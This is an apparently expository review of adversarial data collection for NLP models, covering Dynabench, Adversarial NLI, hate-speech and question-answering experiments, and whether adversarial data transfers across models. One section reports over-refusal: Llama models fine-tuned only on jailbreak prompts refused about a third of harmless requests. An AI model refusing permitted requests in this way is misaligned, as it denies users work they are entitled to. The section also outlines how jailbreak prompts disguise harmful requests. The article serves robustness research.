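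Adversarial examples cost more to collect than ordinary ones. Dataset creators report that obtaining and checking an example cost about \$0.50 for SNLI and \$0.64 for MultiNLI, but closer to \$1.00 for Adversarial NLI. (It is unclear whether the \$1.00 covers any example or only a confirmed model error, and the difference is large because so few examples are confirmed errors.) The extra cost comes from failed attempts and from checking. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise as models improved, but they bet that harder tests would stay useful for long enough to justify the expense. They have been partly right about Adversarial NLI, which still distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones seven years later.

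All four tasks have answers that other people can confirm. Kiela and colleagues left out tasks in which a model writes free text, because it is harder to establish that the model was wrong. They suggested that one solution would be simply to ask the annotator whether the text was good enough.

### Four rounds of hate speech

For the hate speech task, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, hired and trained 20 analysts, who were paid £16 an hour. The analysts first tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. They wrote roughly 10,000 entries per round, 54% of them hateful. Unlike Dinan and colleagues' workers, they wrote both hateful entries that the model would miss and harmless entries that it would wrongly flag.

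From round 2 on, half of the entries were existing entries that an analyst had changed just enough to flip the label, for instance by replacing "black people" with "the local council". These edits might stop a model from relying on single words, because nearly the same words appear under both labels. Analysts made the edits without seeing the model's predictions.

The instructions changed every time:

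| Round | What was new | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysts used their own ideas | 54.7% |
| 2 | A list of 22 strategies from earlier research; half of the entries were edits | 34.3% |
| 3 | Real hateful posts as inspiration; a ban on templates | 27.8% |
| 4 | A particular group for each analyst to focus on | 27.7% |

The templates were sentences that analysts reused, changing only the name of the group. Analysts told the organizers they did this partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their error rates once they had found a weakness. The error rate over all rounds was 36.6%, which doesn't match the 43.90% that Kiela and colleagues give for a dataset of the same size.

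Vidgen and colleagues also tested the models on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short texts that probe 29 abilities, such as telling hate apart from a text that quotes it to condemn it. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first target model to 95% for the fourth. The best outside system that HateCheck's makers had tried, a commercial toxicity classifier, got 77%. The fourth model did about equally well on hateful texts (95%) and harmless ones (93%). Having people try to fool the models with both kinds of text may have helped, although the second model still got only 67% of the harmless texts right.

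HateCheck is only a partly independent test. Many of the strategies on the round 2 list target the same weaknesses as its tests, and 21 entries in the training data match HateCheck texts apart from capitals and punctuation. *Learning from the Worst* also shares two of its four authors with HateCheck. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, and add that a good score shows only that a model lacks certain weaknesses.

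The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The public datasets mix hate speech with general toxicity, while the analysts used a narrower definition that excludes insults against individuals, so the first model may have failed often because it had learned a different definition. Forty thousand carefully labelled entries from the same analysts, with no model in the loop, might have produced much of the same gain.

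### Editing a real sentence or starting from nothing

Reusing templates is another writing habit that produces annotation artifacts. While building *DynaSent*, a sentiment dataset of 121,634 sentences, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried a remedy in small pilots on Dynabench. Some workers saw a sentence from a Yelp review and could edit it to fool the model, while others wrote their sentences from scratch.

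Edited sentences were longer and closer in length to real ones. They also used a wider vocabulary, even when Potts and colleagues took the same number of words from each sentence to control for length. Some workers changed a few words of the starting sentence and others rewrote most of it, but almost nobody copied it or ignored it completely. Workers without a starting sentence kept reusing the same tricks. For example, dozens of their sentences attribute an opinion to someone and then deny it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong".

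After the pilots, Potts and colleagues collected only edited sentences and kept the invented ones out of the test sets. The pilots show that editing produces more natural and more varied text, but not that this text is better to train on, because they compared the sentences and not models trained on them.

The project reports error rates of 47% in round 1 and 19% in round 2, but the two rounds collected sentences in different ways. In round 1, software searched existing Yelp reviews for sentences that the first model had probably misjudged, such as a sentence from a one-star review that the model called positive. In round 2, workers wrote sentences to try to fool a retrained model. That model was harder to fool, but Potts and colleagues also attribute the low rate to workers who misunderstood the goal and entered sentences that the model got right. Many other workers wrote sentences with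 mixed feelings. Checkers often labelled these "mixed", a label the model could not give, so they didn't count as successes.

The round 2 test set is no better as a measure of progress, because Potts and colleagues selected its examples to bring the retrained model down to chance (33.3). The original model scores 56.8 on the same set, so the comparison makes the improved model look worse.

### Reading a falling error rate

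As the changes between rounds of Adversarial NLI showed, an error rate depends on the attack as well as on the model. Write $e(f, a)$ for the share of attempts that fool a model $f$ under an attack $a$, where $a$ covers the annotators, their pay, the texts and the number of tries. If both the model and the attack change between round 1 and a later round $t$, the change in the error rate has two parts:

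$$e(f_t, a_t) - e(f_1, a_1) = \big[e(f_t, a_t) - e(f_1, a_t)\big] + \big[e(f_1, a_t) - e(f_1, a_1)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the two models under the same attack, which is the comparison we want. The second uses the old model to measure the change in the attack. A falling error rate gives only the sum of the two.

Dinan and colleagues published enough to separate the change in the attack from the change in the model, because their workers always had to beat the original model as well as the newest one. In round 1, 74.3% of messages got past the original model. In round 3, only 19.1% got past the newest model, a fall of 55 points. But 83.2% of those round 3 messages got past the original model, so the attack had become 9 points more effective, and the retrained model was 64 points better than the original on the same messages. These rates rely on the workers' own judgement that a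 message was offensive. A drift towards milder messages can't explain the fall, though, because both models would have let more of them through. Of these projects, this one gives the clearest evidence that retraining made a model harder to fool.

The improvement was limited to the kind of attack that workers had been using. Dinan and colleagues next let them reply to part of a conversation, against the same original model and the model from the end of round 3. One person in an example says that they like reading more than cooking, and the worker's reply is that reading the menu doesn't count. Nothing in the reply is offensive by itself. Now 76.8% of messages got past both models, up from 18.3% in round 3. (The workers' average score also went up, from 1.6 to 2.89 out of five. With two tries per point, that would fit a success rate of about 35%, so one of the two figures may be wrong.)

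The results for hate speech are more mixed. Vidgen and colleagues tested each model on test sets from every round, which include both failed and successful attempts to fool a model. The scores are macro-F1, which here gives hateful and harmless entries equal weight.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Target in round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
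| Target in round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Target in round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The first target model scored 44.8 on the entries written against it, and the fourth scored 76.0 on the entries written against it, 31 points more. But the first target also scores 60.9 on the round 4 entries, so about half of the difference comes from a change in the entries and the other half from better models. This makes sense because the analysts had aimed the round 1 entries at the first target, and half of the later entries were edits made without any feedback.

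Vidgen and colleagues argue that the falling error rate, if anything, understates the improvement, since the analysts became more skilled. But the analysts may have got better at finding the current model's weaknesses while spending less time on an earlier model's. To separate these two effects, some analysts would have had to keep attacking the first model.

When an error rate stops falling, the cause is just as ambiguous. The rate barely changed between rounds 3 and 4, from 27.8% to 27.7%, which could mean that retraining had stopped helping or that the analysts were improving as fast as the model. The test scores suggest that retraining had stopped helping. The fourth target model scored higher than the third by about a point or less on three of the four test sets and a point lower on the other, whereas the third had scored up to 14 points higher than the second. Agreement between annotators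 had also dropped sharply after round 2, so more of the later entries may have no clear answer for a model to learn.

The rate at which annotators fool a model can also fall even as the model forgets earlier skills. Kiela and colleagues warn of cyclical "progress", in which annotators concentrate on one weakness and the retrained model loses something it had learned before. They recommend testing every new model on the data from all previous rounds and on good conventional tests. They also expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers do, so a model that one group rarely fools may be fooled more often by another.

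This applies to models of any size, including those that aren't classifiers. If fewer attacks succeed after developers retrain a large language model, the drop means little until someone also tries the new attacks on the old model.

### After 2022

At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short configuration file. By then the platform had collected 559,229 examples from 5,595 crowdworkers, in 38 rounds across 24 tasks. Some groups were already using it for purposes other than collecting data. The organizers of a machine translation contest, for example, used only its leaderboard and model-testing service.

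According to a notice in the original code repository, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, Facebook then handed the platform to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for tests of computing speed. The platform had over 1,800 registered users when MLCommons announced its plans for it. In 2023 it hosted the leaderboards for DataPerf, a set of contests in choosing and improving training data, according to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the organizers of a contest in training language models on small amounts of text also used the platform for submissions and rankings.

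At the end of 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Dynabench to collect preference data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They built their own interface on the platform, where 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening prompt, rated up to four models' responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they liked best. They chose their own prompts, some on values or controversial subjects, and nobody asked them to make a model fail. Researchers still use the ratings to train models on individual people's preferences, for instance in *PRISM-X* (2026).

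Around the same time, MLCommons merged the Dynabench and DataPerf teams into one working group. In July 2025 the group's web page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, still listed plans to support existing Dynabench tasks and add three new ones a year, along with the goal of finding sustainable funding. It is unclear whether anyone is still running adversarial rounds on the platform in late 2026.

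## Do the gains carry over to examples nobody wrote to fool a model?

Most of the large gains so far appeared on tests that people wrote to fool a model. There is less evidence on ordinary tests. Adversarial data did not change RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI, and it helped Dinan and colleagues' model on standard offensive messages a little less than standard data did. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports the most careful test. It randomly assigned people to write questions either against a model or in the usual way, then trained models on those questions. Compared with models trained on standard questions, those trained on adversarial questions usually scored higher on other adversarial tests and lower on a broad collection of outside datasets.

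### How the experiment worked

In this kind of question answering, a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, nine years after work began, the answer to "How long did the bridge take to build?" is "nine years". Kaushik and colleagues first trained the two target models, BERT and the newer ELECTRA, on about 23,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches.

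The 741 question writers were split at random into three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model in the loop. All three worked from the same pool of passages for the same base pay, but writers in the adversarial groups earned a bonus when they fooled the model. Without random assignment, one dataset might have turned out better just because better writers had worked on it. The groups still differed in the bonus, which may have made the adversarial writers try harder in general.

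Kaushik and colleagues then built three kinds of training set:

- Fooled: questions that the target model got wrong.
- Random: questions drawn at random from everything the same adversarial group wrote, whether or not they fooled the model.
- Standard: questions from the group with no model.

The researchers matched the sets so that questions that had fooled a model, random questions and standard questions were equal in number and covered the same passages. Any difference in results therefore could not be due to more data or easier subjects. They trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on the sets and scored them by exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model picks out exactly the right words.

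### Better on adversarial tests, worse on most others

RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on standard questions. The test was one of several that an earlier project had collected from people trying to fool question-answering models. Nobody in this experiment had written questions to fool RoBERTa, so the gain doesn't come only from correcting one model's particular weaknesses.

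The ranking reversed on the twelve datasets of MRQA, a 2019 contest in making question-answering models work on unfamiliar data. Their sources include news, trivia, school exams and medicine. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 when trained on standard data. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% with standard data and 23.5% with adversarial data. That is a large difference, given that the two training sets were the same size, used the same passages and differed only in how people wrote the questions.

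DROP was an exception, where adversarial data had the advantage. Its creators had also asked workers to write questions that a model running in the background could not answer, and many of these questions require counting or comparing numbers. So although DROP is an outside dataset, it is also an adversarial test.

The exception suggests that each kind of training data works best on tests that people wrote in a similar way. If so, the results on MRQA are poor mainly because most existing datasets are not adversarial. I doubt that similarity explains everything, because several MRQA datasets don't look much like the standard questions either. SearchQA, for instance, takes its questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose writers never saw the passages. Even if similarity did explain everything, a developer whose users mostly ask ordinary questions would have reason to prefer the standard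 data.

Better resistance to new attacks is weak evidence of better performance on ordinary inputs. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained models on human attacks plus synthetic imitations of them. Compared with training on the human attacks alone, this raised accuracy on two later, unseen rounds of Adversarial NLI from 32.5% to 43.4% and from 29.4% to 40.2%. The gains are substantial, but the later rounds are also adversarial, so the results don't establish whether accuracy improves on ordinary inputs.

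Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, against models that never changed. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* therefore hypothesized that many rounds would overcome the problem.

### Why would successful attacks make worse training data?

Kaushik and colleagues found that questions drawn at random from the adversarial groups usually trained better models than questions that had fooled the target model. This finding gets less attention than their main result, but it may be more useful. The difference between successful and failed attacks is probably larger than the one they measured, because the random sets include some successful attacks.

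This casts some doubt on the idea behind adversarial collection, that a model's mistakes are the most valuable examples to train it on. It also suggests that collectors shouldn't discard the attempts that failed to fool the model. Adversarial NLI kept them, and they make up most of its training set, so its good results don't show that confirmed errors alone would have worked as well.

There are at least three possible explanations. The simplest is that successful attacks cover less of the task. Writers who find a weakness tend to use it again, as the hate speech analysts did with their templates, so a training set made only of successes contains fewer ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues matched the passages, which rules out a narrower range of subjects as the cause. But they found that adversarial writers asked a different mix of question types, so a narrower range of questions could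 be the cause.

Another possibility is that the successful questions are too hard to learn from. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) relies on a distinction between "hard-to-learn" examples, which a model consistently gets wrong throughout training, and "ambiguous" examples, for which its confidence in the right answer goes up and down. Earlier research had found that training on ambiguous examples makes models more robust. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues picked ambiguous examples from MultiNLI, had GPT-3 write new ones with similar patterns of reasoning, and paid people to check, label and sometimes revise them.

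RoBERTa did better on eight outside tests after training on the roughly 103,000 new examples than after training on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. It also beat versions trained on MultiNLI combined with other NLI datasets. No one wrote the new examples to fool a model, so a dataset can be challenging and useful without adversarial writers. But the method changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing ambiguous examples.

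Later evidence on whether difficult examples help is mixed. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that direct preference optimization, a method that skips the reward model, worked better after filtering out examples with a high validation loss, meaning those the model did badly on when they were held out of training. Larger models could benefit from more difficult examples than smaller models could. If the same holds for question answering, a question that was too hard for BERT to learn from in 2021 might be useful to a larger model now.

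*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) points the other way. In its reinforcement learning experiments on maths problems, training on the hardest subset gave the best results. On an outside test, a 15-question competition paper, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on its original score only after training on the hardest subset. The score rose by a fifth, from 33.3% to 40%, which amounts to six correct answers instead of five. That is too little evidence to say much about transfer. The setting also favours hard examples, because maths problems have definite answers and the model learns from its own attempts.

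The last explanation is label errors. If a writer marks the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the question counts as having fooled the model. Mistakes are therefore more common in the fooled set than in the random set. Kaushik and colleagues validated only about 20% of the questions, so many mistakes could have reached the training data. The same goes for unclear questions. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, found that people trying to stump newer language models sometimes wrote questions that were ambiguous, subjective or confusing to humans as well.

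The data from this experiment cannot separate these explanations. They also overlap, since a badly worded question is both harder to learn from and more likely to have a wrong label. A follow-up could check every question that fooled the model, remove the faulty ones, and train again with sets of equal size. If the remaining questions still produced a worse model than the random ones, label errors would not be the main cause. Separating narrow coverage from difficulty would take another comparison, with the same mix of question types in both sets.

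### A similar experiment with the opposite result

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison as part of a larger study of tools that suggest questions to annotators. They too assigned workers at random to write standard or adversarial questions about passages from the same set, with equal pay and a bonus for fooling the model. But they had three other people check every question, and they removed work by anyone whose questions were less than 80% valid.

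They collected 2,000 validated questions of each kind and trained ELECTRA on each set. The scores below are F1, which here gives partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the correct one. SQuAD is a standard dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the adversarial tests are named after the models people tried to fool.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Adversarial: BiDAF | Adversarial: BERT | Adversarial: RoBERTa | MRQA |
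|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |

As before, adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests. But this time they also raised MRQA scores by almost 7 points, and they lowered SQuAD scores by less than a point. They took only slightly longer to write, with a median of 61.5 seconds per question compared with 57.2 seconds for standard ones.

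Label errors may have caused part of the problem, and checking every question may have partly fixed it, but the two experiments also differ importantly in the strength of the model in the loop. This time the model was much stronger, the best on the Dynabench leaderboard, and only 1.86% of the adversarial questions were confirmed to have fooled it. At that rate, about 37 of the 2,000 training questions had fooled it. The adversarial set is therefore far more like Kaushik and colleagues' random sets than their sets of questions that fooled the model. Since so few questions succeeded, people's attempts to write hard ones seem to have been what helped.

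The rest of the study fits this reading. In 15 further settings, adversarial writers also received suggested questions from a second model, which raised the confirmed error rate to between 2% and 10%. All 15 scored below the 58.8 on MRQA that writers achieved without suggestions. Across all 16 adversarial settings, the five with the lowest error rates average 57.5 on MRQA and the five with the highest average 55.9. More fooling did not go with better performance outside adversarial tests, though this is only a correlation because the suggestions also changed the questions in other ways.

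The positive result calls for some caution because the training sets are small, and Bartolo and colleagues mention that adversarial data tends to help more when data is scarce. They also give a single MRQA score, which could hide losses on some of the datasets. In both experiments, adversarial questions help on adversarial tests. Whether they help on ordinary questions seems to depend on how carefully people check the data and whether the training set includes questions that failed to fool the model.

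### Does mixing in ordinary data help?

One could reply to Kaushik and colleagues that nobody should train on adversarial data alone, because it is meant to fill gaps in an ordinary dataset. A fair test would therefore train a model on a mixture of the two. Bartolo and colleagues, for example, found that adding a small sample of SQuAD questions to adversarial training data improved performance on easier questions.

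Kaushik and colleagues also tried adding their new questions to the original training data. Much as before, adversarial questions usually helped more than standard ones on adversarial tests but less on the outside datasets. Mixing ensures that the model sees plenty of ordinary questions, but a developer with a fixed budget for new questions would still have done better on most of the outside datasets by buying standard ones.

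The share of adversarial examples in the training data may matter. *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) varied that share while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Its "human-adversarial" examples are pairs of nearly identical texts with different labels, such as a positive film review and the same review edited to be negative. There was no model in the loop, so the study tests the effect of difficult contrasts rather than of examples written to fool a model. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on 2,000 film reviews. The first column is the share of positive reviews that had a near-copy with the opposite label.

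| Share with a near-copy | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | Tweets | Edited film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.2 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 90.1 | 77.8 | 89.2 |
| 30% | 88.7 | 90.0 | 73.7 | 89.3 |
| 90% | 86.9 | 87.0 | 70.4 | 92.9 |

Accuracy on the edited film reviews, which are the same kind of example, kept rising as the share of near-copies increased to 90%. On the other three tests, accuracy peaked at a 10% share, and at 90% it was lower than with no near-copies. Elangovan and colleagues suggest 10% to 30% as a rule of thumb across several tasks. The evidence that a large share hurts is stronger than the evidence that a small share helps. When they repeated the experiment with RoBERTa, a 90% share again did clearly worse than none on all three outside tests, but the smaller shares gave little or no improvement, and accuracy on tweets dropped from 76.6% to between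 63% and 69%.

In the swap experiment, which falls within this range, Adversarial NLI made up about 17% of the mixed training data, and accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI held steady. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) used a similar share to train a language model. Its main safety-training mixture was 15% red-teaming prompts, which people write to provoke harmful responses, and 85% general-purpose data. The researchers expected training on red-teaming prompts alone to impair general performance, and treated it as an upper bound on safety rather than a realistic option.

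### Evidence from language models

No study from 2023 to 2026 seems to have repeated the full experiment with a large language model, assigning people at random to write prompts with or without a model to fool. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) made the nearest comparison in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They compared the prompts that a model failed on most often with a random selection, and tested what mixing could repair. However, they selected existing prompts instead of asking people to write new ones, and trained on good responses instead of preference labels.

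Gupta and colleagues started with 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which put a harmful request inside something like a role-play to get past a model's safety training. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered each prompt 64 times, and three other models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that sometimes worked, paired each with one of Llama's own safe answers, and trained Llama on either the hardest half or a random half. In the mixed versions, they alternated these prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

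| Training prompts | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

Training on jailbreaks alone nearly stopped the attacks, but the model refused about a third of ordinary harmless requests. Training on the same number of plain harmless prompts barely changed the refusal rate, so the jailbreak data was responsible. A likely cause is that every training prompt was harmful, which made refusing anything suspicious a good strategy. Dinan and colleagues' classifier had a similar problem with false alarms after workers wrote only offensive messages. The jailbreaks' difficulty was not the main cause, because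 training on a random half of them did about as much damage as training on the hardest half.

Mixing in harmless prompts helped a lot but did not restore the original behaviour. Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks had risen by 61 points with the hardest half and 56 points with the random half. Mixing reversed 57% of the first increase and 86% of the second, but only 31% and 51% in a 3-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues had chosen harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, reasoning that plain ones don't teach the model to tell a suspicious style from a harmful request.

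Once the harmless prompts were included, selecting for difficulty became a trade-off. In both models, the hardest half gave about 3 points better protection against jailbreaks than the random half, but led to 11 to 19 points more refusals of harmless lookalikes. Kaushik and colleagues found something similar when they compared questions that had fooled a model with random ones, although here the hardest half had a clear advantage on the attacks themselves. Gupta and colleagues tested only two small models from one family, and they chose the halfway cutoff after looking at how difficulty was distributed.

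An earlier experiment found a similar loss on unrelated tasks. In *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a version of Google's PaLM 2 on prompts meant to make it get sums wrong. The model became more resistant, including to some hand-written attacks of kinds it had not trained on. But it did worse on a selection of other tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests.

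## Is data collected against one model useful for another?

Developers usually replace a model long before they replace its training data, so they train the next model on examples that people wrote to fool the current one. The next model may have different weaknesses, and if every model did, adversarial data would lose most of its value once the model it targeted was replaced. In the experiments, training data mostly carried over. A strong model learned almost as much from questions written to fool a much weaker model as from questions written to fool itself. Tests carry over less well, because they are harder for the targeted model and its close relatives than for other models.

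### Three opponents

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) collected 12,000 questions against each of three question-answering models: BiDAF, which predates BERT, BERT itself, and RoBERTa. All three models had been trained on SQuAD, and workers wrote questions about SQuAD passages. Workers highlighted the answer to each question and kept trying until the model answered one incorrectly, judged against the highlighted answer. Only those questions went into the dataset. Each set has 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing.

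| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's F1 on SQuAD | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Minutes per batch of up to five questions | 9.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Test questions that a retrained copy gets exactly right | 11.6% | 18.9% | 16.1% |

The success rates rely on the writers' own answers, so they aren't verified error rates. These were also three separate static collections, so the falling success rate reflects better networks and is not evidence about the effect of retraining.

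### Does a retrained copy make the same mistakes?

The attacked model got every question wrong, by design. Bartolo and colleagues then trained ten new copies of each model on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The last row of the table gives the copies' average scores. Almost one in five of the questions that fooled BERT did so only because of chance in a single training run, compared with about one in nine for BiDAF.

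Most of the questions were still hard for the copies, which got 57% to 75% of ordinary SQuAD questions exactly right. The workers had mainly found weaknesses that come from the network and its training data. Adversarial training has to beat the copies' scores to count as a success, because a model gains this much without learning anything new.

Questions that fool one model can be just as hard for another. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, a RoBERTa model trained on the same data as the attacked BERT gave exactly the right answer to only 7.3% of the questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 32.7% of standard questions. A copy of BERT retrained on half the data got 8.4%, so switching to a stronger model helped no more than retraining the old one. Label errors may explain part of this.

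### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

To test whether the data helps other models, Bartolo and colleagues trained each network separately on each set of 10,000 questions and on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over ten runs. The three middle columns are the adversarial tests, each named after the model the workers attacked.

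| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training RoBERTa on questions aimed at BiDAF raised its score on questions aimed at RoBERTa from 22.1 to 39.9. Training it on questions aimed at RoBERTa itself raised the score to 41.0. That 1.1-point difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so RoBERTa got nearly the whole benefit from data aimed at a far weaker model. The gain is also much larger than retraining alone would produce, since a copy of RoBERTa trained on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions scored only 26.7 on the same test.

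On every other test in the table, the BiDAF questions were the most useful of the three adversarial sets. On the test aimed at BERT, BERT scored 48.8 after training on the BiDAF questions and 47.9 after training on questions aimed at BERT. This is hard to explain if adversarial data works by fixing the weaknesses of one particular model. More likely, the workers' questions required skills that ordinary SQuAD questions rarely test, and those skills helped on all three sets.

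BiDAF itself learned almost nothing from the questions collected against it. After training on them, it scored 11.6 on its own adversarial test, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions, and its score on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.9. The data collected against this weak model therefore helped stronger models but not BiDAF, which suits a developer who plans to train a stronger successor.

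Test questions collected against a weak model stop being challenging sooner than those collected against a stronger one. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the BiDAF test, not far below the 78.5 of a single human answerer. By 2020 that test left little room for improvement, but training questions from the same collection still helped the newest models.

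Other datasets support the conclusion that data collected against one model is useful for training another. Nie and colleagues also trained XLNet, which their workers never attacked, on Adversarial NLI together with the older datasets. It averaged 55.1% over the three test sets, slightly more than RoBERTa and well above BERT. In the long experiment of *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ALBERT also learned more from examples written to fool RoBERTa than from standard ones.

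### The cost on ordinary questions

The first column of the table shows that the stronger the model in the loop during data collection, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary SQuAD questions after training on that data. Its F1 fell from 80.0 to 75.1 to 72.1. BERT's F1 also fell, from 80.6 to 75.7 to 71.7. Scores on Natural Questions follow the same order.

This explains why two descriptions of the experiment seem to conflict. The abstract of *Beat the AI* reports "strong generalisation" to ordinary data, though it also mentions the decline. Kiela and colleagues, who include Bartolo, later cited the experiment as evidence that training only on adversarial data harms performance on ordinary questions. The first description fits training on the questions written against BiDAF, which lowered RoBERTa's score by less than 3 points on SQuAD and raised it by 4 on Natural Questions. The second fits training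 on the questions written against RoBERTa, which lowered its score by 11 points on SQuAD and about 1 on Natural Questions. SQuAD also favours the model trained on ordinary questions, since those questions came from the same collection. Neither kind of training data has that advantage on Natural Questions, where the losses are smaller.

The likely cause is that beating a stronger model requires more unusual questions. Bartolo and colleagues examined 100 questions from each dataset. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the questions from SQuAD, 42% of those from Natural Questions, and 8% of those written to beat BiDAF. Questions that need outside knowledge or several steps of inference became more common as the target model got stronger. A model trained only on these adversarial questions sees few ordinary ones. Bartolo and colleagues also mention that BERT and RoBERTa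 may have been too weak to learn properly from questions designed to beat them. In that case, a larger model might suffer less, but the researchers had no stronger network to try.

A strong opponent doesn't always have this effect. *Models in the Loop* used an even stronger opponent, yet adversarial questions helped on outside datasets. This may be because that experiment also kept the questions that failed to fool the model, while *Beat the AI* kept only the questions that fooled it.

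### What combined training restores

Bartolo and colleagues also added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set. These are again RoBERTa's F1 scores.

| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| Plus those written against BiDAF | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| Plus those written against BERT | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
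| Plus those written against RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| Plus all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

When the adversarial questions were mixed with ordinary ones, the drop in performance on SQuAD disappeared and the scores on all three adversarial tests rose. The ranking of the training sets also changed, and the questions aimed at RoBERTa became the most useful on every adversarial test, though by small margins. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the hardest questions overfits to them, and that adding many ordinary questions prevents this. If so, a developer who can mix in ordinary data would do best to collect against a strong model, as Kiela and colleagues recommend, while one who trains on adversarial data alone might do better collecting against a weaker model.

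The mixtures contained 10% to 26% adversarial questions, and Kiela and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when one kind of data greatly outnumbers the other. A more serious limitation is that the only ordinary data used to test the mixtures was SQuAD, which also made up most of their training data. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* found that mixing protected performance on the ordinary data in the mixture but not on ordinary data in general. When questions that had fooled BERT were added to RoBERTa's original training data, RoBERTa's F1 on the original kind of question fell only from 80.5 to 80.0, but its F1 on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset that was not in the mixture, fell from 59.6 to 48.6. Adding the same number of standard questions instead left the TriviaQA score at 59.8.

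### The same worry in active learning

Active learning researchers met this problem earlier. When a model chooses which examples people label, the dataset reflects that model's uncertainties. Settles pointed out in 2009 that such a dataset may be less useful for another kind of model. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) calls this the "test of time" and notes that researchers rarely check for it.

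Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this by using one model to choose training examples, training a different model on them, and comparing the result with training on a random sample of the same size. In text classification, the chosen examples beat the random sample in only 37.5% of cases, compared with 60.9% when the same model chose the examples and trained on them. For example, an LSTM that classified sentences as subjective or objective scored 87.6% with examples it had chosen itself, 86.7% with random ones and 85.8% with examples another network had chosen. These differences are small, but a developer who changed models would often have done better to skip active learning. In a second task, finding names in text, the chosen examples consistently helped even after a change of model.

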